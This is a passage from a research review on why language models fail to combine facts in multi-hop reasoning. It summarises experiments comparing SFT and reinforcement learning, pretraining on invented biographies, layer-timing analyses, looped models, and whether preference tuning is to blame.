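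He and colleagues also ran a small test on tool use, where a model turns a request into calls to software functions. Training on requests that needed one call didn't carry over well to requests that needed several. But the calls in this test could run in parallel, with none depending on another's result, so a model could also fail because it had learned to always make exactly one call, rather than because it had trouble with chaining.

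### Copying common patterns

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, looked for this kind of habit in models' wrong answers. They used four standard tests of compositional generalisation. In one, SCAN, the model translates commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. The test commands combine familiar words in new ways or need longer answers than those in training.

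One study compared SFT with GRPO after an initial round of SFT, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GRPO did better on every test, though often by only 1 to 3 points. On the longer SCAN commands, Llama's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 18.5% with a simple reward for correct answers, and to 23.4% with extra credit for using the right actions and the right structure.

To measure copying, Fu and Liu took the models' wrong answers on two of the tests and counted how often each three-token sequence had appeared in the training answers, ignoring sequences that were also in the correct answer. The SFT models' mistakes contained more of the common training sequences than the GRPO models' did. So SFT made the models more likely to reuse familiar patterns, and GRPO weakened this tendency without removing it.

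With more tries, however, SFT caught up with GRPO. On the longer SCAN commands, the results were as follows.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| GRPO, simple reward | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| GRPO, extra credit | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

Given ten attempts, the SFT model found about as many right answers as the two GRPO models, but it was less likely to give them on the first try. In terms of the three readings of a failure, SFT had hidden these answers rather than destroyed them, or at least had not destroyed any that GRPO could recover. About three quarters of the problems remained unsolved with every method.

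SFT also did worse on long problems in the experiments with data structures. He and colleagues trained a model to imitate step-by-step solutions, which they wrote by filling in templates. It did well on problems of the length it was trained on but much worse on longer ones, where the model trained with reinforcement learning did better. Templated solutions are especially repetitive, so more varied ones might have narrowed the gap.

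### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in starting ability explain much of the conflict. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models trained on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the earlier SFT had included some two-part chains, and not at all if it had included only single problems. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model had seen no chains in its SFT. But reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never succeeds, and their model then practised pairs, which it could sometimes solve, whereas the models in *Select and Improve* went straight to longer chains.

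*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much SFT before reinforcement learning can matter. On problems that chained four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone, even with twice as much training. SFT on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With an easier set of functions, accuracy was 48% after SFT and 61% after reinforcement learning.

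| Experiment | Combined examples before reinforcement learning | Practised in reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None in the task's SFT | Pairs | Three-function accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% |
| *Select and Improve* | None | Three to five parts | No improvement |
| *Select and Improve* | Two-part chains | Three to five parts | Large improvement |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | None | Chains of four | Below 3% |
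| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | Yes | Chains of four | Rose from about 40% to 50% |
| Ma and Anand | None | Mixed depths | At most 1% of two-step problems in 64 attempts |
| Ma and Anand | 100 two-step programs | One to five steps | 2.1 points more in 64 attempts, nothing by 512 |

Shortcuts in the data can also make a model look better at combining skills than it is. Some pairs of string functions need only one step, such as when a function that removes everything except letters is applied to an ordinary word and leaves it unchanged. This may help explain why the model that practised only single functions solved some two-function problems. It can't explain the success of the model that practised pairs, because shortcuts would have helped both models with three functions, and only the model that practised pairs made any progress on those.

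The string and grid tasks also differ in what the model has to work out. A string problem gives the functions and their order, so the model only has to apply them, and it can write out each step. A grid problem gives the result, and the model has to find the operations that produce it. The main grid models also could not write out their reasoning. Training can plausibly teach a model to keep applying the next function at any length, but no equally simple procedure finds an unknown program.

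Ma and Anand tried adding written reasoning to the SFT examples, but it made the results worse. With 250 two-step examples, models that wrote out their reasoning solved 23–26% of new problems in 64 attempts, compared with 33% for the model that didn't. GRPO then added at most 3 to 4 points, which still left them behind. However, a program had generated the reasoning in the examples from templates, and the models often wrote reasoning that didn't match their answers, such as describing one operation and then using another. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a model that reasons well could learn more from GRPO.

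Depth affects all of these results. In the string task, accuracy fell from 64% with two functions to 27% with three and about 15% with four, so whether the model appears to succeed depends on the depth tested. The grid models barely generalised beyond the depth they were trained on, much like the models trained with GRPO on historical dates. The structure of a problem also affects its difficulty. Park and colleagues found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and new arrangements of operations, but learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones. The models continued to struggle with expressions like a − (b ÷ (c + d)), where the nested operations are on the right. This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest.

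### Starting from a preference-tuned model

Several of these experiments began with models that had already been preference-tuned, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models still learned to combine functions and commands in new ways, so preference tuning had not prevented them from learning this.

Ma and Anand come closest to a direct comparison. They fine-tuned the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 450 one-step and 100 two-step grid programs. With 16 attempts at each new two-step problem, the base model solved 6.6% and the Instruct model 9.8%. They chose the learning rate using the Instruct model and ran each version only once, so the Instruct model's lead could easily be due to that choice or to chance. The SFT might also have undone some rigidity left by Meta's post-training. But if that post-training had seriously damaged the model's ability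 to learn new combinations, the Instruct version should have ended up well behind.

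## Composition failures in models that were never preference-tuned

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, has a large compositionality gap even though its developers trained it only to predict text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Layer-Order Inversion* on two- to four-hop questions about real people, places and works. The table shows how often each model failed when it could recall every fact separately. The Llama 3 8B in the table is apparently the base version.

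| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 298 of 531 (56%) | 366 of 499 (73%) | 178 of 220 (81%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 420 of 1,029 (41%) | 477 of 807 (59%) | 397 of 672 (59%) |

GPT-J was never preference-tuned, so preference tuning can't have caused its failures. The true composition gap may be even larger, since some correct answers could have been guessed or memorised. These counts don't show why GPT-J failed, because nobody controlled which facts appeared together in its training text. Experiments with invented facts are better for finding the cause.

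### A hundred thousand invented people

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on their biographies. Each person had a birthday, a city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. The training data included five wordings of each biography, with the facts in different orders.

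The team split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group. This let them add text about the first group that never mentioned anyone in the second. After pretraining, they used small adapters to fine-tune the models to answer questions, with ordinary SFT and no preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

Without any added text, the models answered at least 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Including two-hop questions in the fine-tuning raised the first group's score to 8% at most and left the second group's at 1%. Models with 354 and 774 million parameters did no better on the second group than the smallest, with 124 million.

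The team then tried nine ways of adding text about the first group. Some sentences left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and others named her ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). The team also wrote both versions in a structured format that labels the person, the relation and the value. The table gives results for the 124-million-parameter model. The first group's scores cover only people whose questions the team left out of fine-tuning.

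| Text added about the first group | First group, two hops | Second group, two hops | Second group, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences without the friend's name | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences with the friend's name | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Structured, without the name | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Structured, with the name | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 1% | 82% |

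The added text took up 70% of the training data, which left less room for biographies, so in some runs the model recalled far fewer single facts about the second group. A Llama-style model of the same size also failed to recall many of these facts in some runs, but not all. With structured text that left out the friend's name, this model recalled 99% of the single facts about the second group, so missing knowledge can't explain why it answered only 1% of the two-hop questions about that group, compared with 77% for the first.

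The first group's success is harder to interpret, because "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" directly answers the two-hop question. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't describe keeping the matching sentences out of pretraining, so the model may have memorised that sentence as one more fact about Marcus. This would explain why sentences that named Delia Crane didn't help, and why even the first group's accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1%. The team also suspects that the model learned associations about particular people from the text rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

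The 76% figure is a little uncertain. A separate breakdown, which counts only questions whose parts the model answered correctly, gives 60% for the same mixture. The two figures should be almost the same, because the model knew 99% of the single facts about these people. But the second group scored at or near zero in both analyses, and this result matters most for the rival view.

### A two-hop question in seven short sentences

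These models are tiny by current standards, and they had to recall every fact from memory. *Physics of Language Models* tested much larger models on an easier problem, where the prompt contains all the facts. It pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of web text, and tested them before any SFT or reinforcement learning.

The prompt gives the birth years of three people, as in "Ann was born in 1987." Three more statements each link a new person to one of the first three, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann." The model then has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Choosing one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

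Almost every model scored within five points of the one-third expected from guessing. The exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, which reached about 50%. If a model guesses whenever it fails to link the facts, a score of 50% means it links them about a quarter of the time (0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5). This advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. Yet when a prompt stated the person's birth year directly, without background text, all the models answered correctly at least 99% of the time.

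So a model trained on a trillion tokens can still have trouble with one of the simplest possible two-hop questions. This strongly supports the rival view, but a low score doesn't show that the ability is missing. Jin and colleagues used a tiny adapter to reveal that a model of the same size had a hidden ability to follow chains. A base model might also do better at the birth-year task after seeing a few worked examples.

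The larger DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models in Detkov and colleagues' tests could chain two facts from the prompt, but they had also been post-trained, so either their scale or their tuning could explain their success.

*Physics of Language Models* argues that post-training is a poor time to teach such skills. It cites an earlier experiment with a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions. Small adapters couldn't teach that model to correct errors, and full fine-tuning worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining. The paper therefore recommends including two-hop examples well before the first trillion tokens. In the experiments on string functions, however, reinforcement learning did teach a model to chain functions, which suggests that the paper is too pessimistic about reasoning in written steps, though latent reasoning may be harder to add late.

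### Running out of layers

A Transformer processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and an ordinary one uses each layer only once per token. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, argue that this can leave a model with too few suitable layers for the second hop. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they describe three steps:

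1. Early layers work out, at the word "Imagine", that the performer is John Lennon.
2. Middle layers pass this information to the last word of the prompt.
3. Later layers look up Lennon's spouse and produce "Yoko Ono".

The third step fails if the model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only in its early layers, because the computation has already passed those layers by the time Lennon's name is available. When the prompt names Lennon directly, the early layers process his name and can retrieve the fact. The model can therefore recall each fact separately and still fail to combine them.

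To look for these steps, the researchers copied a model's internal state at one word into a separate prompt that made the model describe it. If the description named John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as found. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. The Pythia models had only been pretrained.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The final answer appeared at layers 13.5 and 17.2, respectively. This fits the idea that some bridge entities appear too late. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

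Biran and colleagues then took the internal state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, so that the early layers could process it. This corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which word's state they moved. However, a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes could be luck. The range shows how many failures this method might fix if someone knew in advance which layers to use.

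Models that store more facts may retrieve them at later layers. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented biographies and measured how much information about the answer was readable at each layer. In an ordinary model trained on 20,000 people, this amount reached half its final level 65% of the way through the layers. With 100,000 people, it reached that point 92% of the way through, which would leave almost no layers for the second look-up in a two-hop question. These models were very narrow, so a larger one with the same facts might retrieve them earlier.

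Layer timing also helps explain why written steps are so effective. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text and goes through every layer from the beginning. This works without any tuning. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small Transformers from scratch on short fragments of longer chains, such as B = A + 1 in one place and C = B + 2 in another.

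When asked for a whole chain without examples, these models rarely wrote the steps in the right order, although they calculated each value correctly when given the preceding steps. One worked example greatly improved their accuracy, even though they had never seen a complete chain in training. Chat users rarely provide such an example, so instruction tuning may help simply by teaching a model to write the steps without one, whatever its effect on latent reasoning.

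### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu and colleagues challenge this layer-by-layer account. They applied the same method of reading internal states to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6, so the model can't have been working through the hops in order.

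They call this layer-order inversion, and suggest that early layers recall many things related to the question at once, including possible answers, and later layers then select one. In this view, a model fails because its early layers didn't recall the right answer strongly or its later layers didn't select it. Disrupting early activity at the end of the prompt affected GPT-J more than Llama 3, so GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to have relied more on such early guesses.

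The evidence for inversion is less decisive than the name suggests. In GPT-J's four-hop questions, the answer still appeared later (layer 9.5) than the first bridge entity (layer 5.4). A question that ends by asking for a capital city also activates a few famous capitals before any reasoning has taken place, and some of them will be correct. An answer that is readable at layer 4 might therefore be a lucky association that later layers confirm. Liu and colleagues found no inversion in two-hop questions, so the timing account remains plausible for those, but it probably doesn't extend to longer chains in a simple way.

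### Why the second fact needs practice

The layer-timing account predicts that the second hop is harder to generalise. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this with an eight-layer model trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data stated every fact on its own, but its 273,600 two-hop questions used only 95% of the facts. The researchers then tested the model on new two-hop questions that combined two facts from that 95%, two from the remaining 5%, or one from each group.

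Suppose a model has learned who wrote *Frankenstein* and when Mary Shelley died. Practising "When did the author of *The Last Man* die?" should help it answer "When did the author of *Frankenstein* die?", because Shelley wrote both books and the second hop in both questions is finding when she died. Practising "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" should help much less, because it shares only the first hop.

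The model eventually got every new question right when it had practised both facts. Later in training, it also improved on questions where it had practised only the second fact. If it hadn't practised the second fact, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained.

The researchers attribute this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model reads "Mary Shelley died in", its lower layers find 1851 and the upper layers only have to turn that into an output, so the upper layers never learn to find the year. In the two-hop question, however, Mary Shelley's name becomes available only halfway up, so the upper layers have to look up the year. As evidence, a simple linear formula could predict what the upper layers did almost perfectly on single facts, but not on two-hop questions.

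As a check, the team further trained the upper layers on the facts those layers had not been trained on. They supplied the internal states for the entity and the relation directly and used no two-hop questions. Accuracy on the questions the model had been failing rose substantially.

This asymmetry may explain a result that Balesni and colleagues left unexplained. Their Llama model never linked two invented facts, but it sometimes worked out that Martin Odersky created Nadia's favourite language. In that chain, the invented fact came first and the real one second. Web text surely mentions Scala's creator in many longer contexts, which could have trained the upper layers to recall that fact. If this is right, a chain with a real fact first and an invented one second should fail. It would also explain why the model did so badly on the second group in the biography experiment, since none of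 the facts about those people had ever served as a second hop.

### Using the same layers twice

If composition fails because facts are stored in layers the computation has already passed, an obvious remedy is to run the layers again, as a looped model does. The table shows results for the study's looped GPT-style model, first on the invented facts and then on natural-language questions built from Wikidata.

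| Facts practised in other two-hop questions | Ordinary model | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second only | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| First only | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Looping greatly reduced the failure with the same training facts and no post-training. A Llama-style version scored lower when neither fact had been in a practised question, with 54% on invented facts and 62% on Wikidata.

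In a harder test, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026, *DiscoLoop*) created two sets of 500 invented entities with no facts in common. They trained a looped model on the individual facts from both sets, but on two-hop questions from the first set only. The model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first set and 8.3% of those about the second.

The bridge entity wasn't missing. After the first pass, the model's internal state identified it with a probability of almost 1 in both sets. But that state looked quite different from the vector the model uses when it reads the same entity in a prompt. The second pass therefore received the right name in an unfamiliar form. Fu and colleagues blended the two between passes:

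new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × the vector for the entity's name

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy on both sets was close to 100%. The team hadn't retrained the model, so it must already have contained everything it needed. The model with this hidden ability had no post-training, which shows that pretraining alone can produce the pattern people might otherwise blame on tuning. The team then built the blending into a new design, which learned the task almost perfectly.

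There is also causal evidence that looped models use the bridge entity. In a model trained on chains of invented facts, Massoli and colleagues replaced the internal representation of one bridge entity with that of another. The later entities and the final answer changed to match. When they instead inserted a representation of the same entity taken from a different chain, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases.

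Looping also has limits. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), the source of that model, reports that extra passes let a model follow longer chains, but too many can hurt performance on very complex ones. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) concludes that looping helps models use what they know but doesn't let them store more. That fits Subramani's suspicion that GPT-6 Astra's unusual skill at multi-hop questions comes from its looped design rather than its tuning.

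### Teaching a model that Mary Shelley is Mary Shelley

Another remedy adds simple training examples and leaves the architecture unchanged. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) point out that when a model is trained from scratch on separate facts, nothing in the training requires it to treat "Mary Shelley" as an answer and "Mary Shelley" as part of a question as the same person. They added examples in which the bridge entity is both the input and the correct output, a method they call an identity bridge.

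To see why it helps, they studied a simplified model in which every word in the prompt adds to the score of each possible output. A small version of the argument uses four scores. Training sets some of them to 1, and x is the score needed to answer the two-hop question.

| Input | Score for "Mary Shelley" | Score for "1851" |
|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | 1 | x |
| Mary Shelley | 1, with the identity bridge | 1 |

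Training this kind of model favours tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower when rows share a pattern. For a two-by-two table, its square equals the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. With the identity bridge, and for x up to 1, this is

3 + x² + 2(1 − x) = 4 + (1 − x)²

which is smallest when x = 1. The model therefore gives 1851 a high score for *Frankenstein*, although it never saw the two together.

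Without the identity bridge, the bottom-left score, y, is also unknown, and the same calculation gives 4 + (x − y)² as long as xy is at most 1. Setting both scores to 0 is then just as good as setting both to 1, so nothing pushes the model towards the right year. Lin and colleagues prove that their simplified model answers every new two-hop question correctly with identity examples and enough entities, but gets every one wrong without identity examples. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in another stylised setting.

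However, the remedy works by teaching the model a shortcut that associates *Frankenstein* directly with 1851, without first finding Mary Shelley. This works when each starting entity has only one two-hop answer, but is less useful when the question could concern the book's author, publisher or illustrator. Accuracy fell steadily in GPT-2 and in models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma as the number of first-hop relations increased from one to nine. Starting from smaller initial weights or penalising large ones helped, apparently by making the model represent the bridge entity more consistently.

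Large pretrained models probably already have something like an identity bridge, since they can repeat a name on request, but they seem to take similar shortcuts. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several on single facts, then gave them prompts that named a novel and asked for a city of birth without mentioning the author. On questions the models had learned to answer correctly, the probability of the author's birthplace rose even with these incomplete prompts. A correct answer to a two-hop question is therefore weaker evidence of chaining than it appears, in both base and tuned models.

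### Could tuning still make it worse?

GPT-J's errors show that models can fail to combine facts without preference tuning, but tuning could still make these failures more common. For example, if tuning raised a model's two-hop failure rate from 41% to 60%, the base model would still fail often, and the results of the biography and birth-year experiments could still hold.

Those experiments are also badly suited to detecting extra harm from preference tuning. Accuracy can hardly fall when a model answers only 1% of two-hop questions correctly or is guessing among three birth years. A better test would start with a base model that often succeeds, such as Llama 3 8B, which answered 59% of the two-hop questions correctly when it knew both facts.

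The biography study shows one way fine-tuning could do harm. When Karmim and colleagues updated all of a model's weights on one-hop and two-hop questions about the first group, it learned to answer 99% of the two-hop questions about that group. But its accuracy on single facts about the second group fell to 1%, compared with 93% when they used small adapters. This was heavy SFT on a narrow set of questions, far from ordinary preference tuning, and it destroyed knowledge rather than the ability to combine it. Forgetting facts still causes multi-hop errors, since a model that no longer knows when Mary Shelley died will also get the *Frankenstein* question wrong.

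Based on the layer-timing account, researchers could run a more direct test by measuring the layer at which the bridge entity appears in the Olmo 3 base, SFT and DPO models. In Llama 3 8B, successes and failures differed by only three layers on average. If DPO delayed the bridge entity by that much, and two-hop accuracy fell while knowledge of the single facts stayed the same, there would be good reason to attribute the drop to preference tuning. If the timing didn't change, a drop in accuracy would more likely come from how the model chooses or presents its answer.

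Real pretraining text describes well-known people and places in many ways and often puts related facts close together, so a large model may get the second-hop practice that the small models trained on invented facts lacked. The biography experiment can't show how much this helps. It also didn't include reinforcement learning or distillation, either of which might repair some of the failures.

Ordinary preference tuning seems less likely to repair these failures. The remedies that worked either changed how the model used its layers or trained it in a way that connected a fact's role as an answer with its role in the next question. Training a model on which of two summaries reads better does neither. A preference-tuned model could therefore fail a two-hop question for the same reason as its base model, even if the tuning did no damage.
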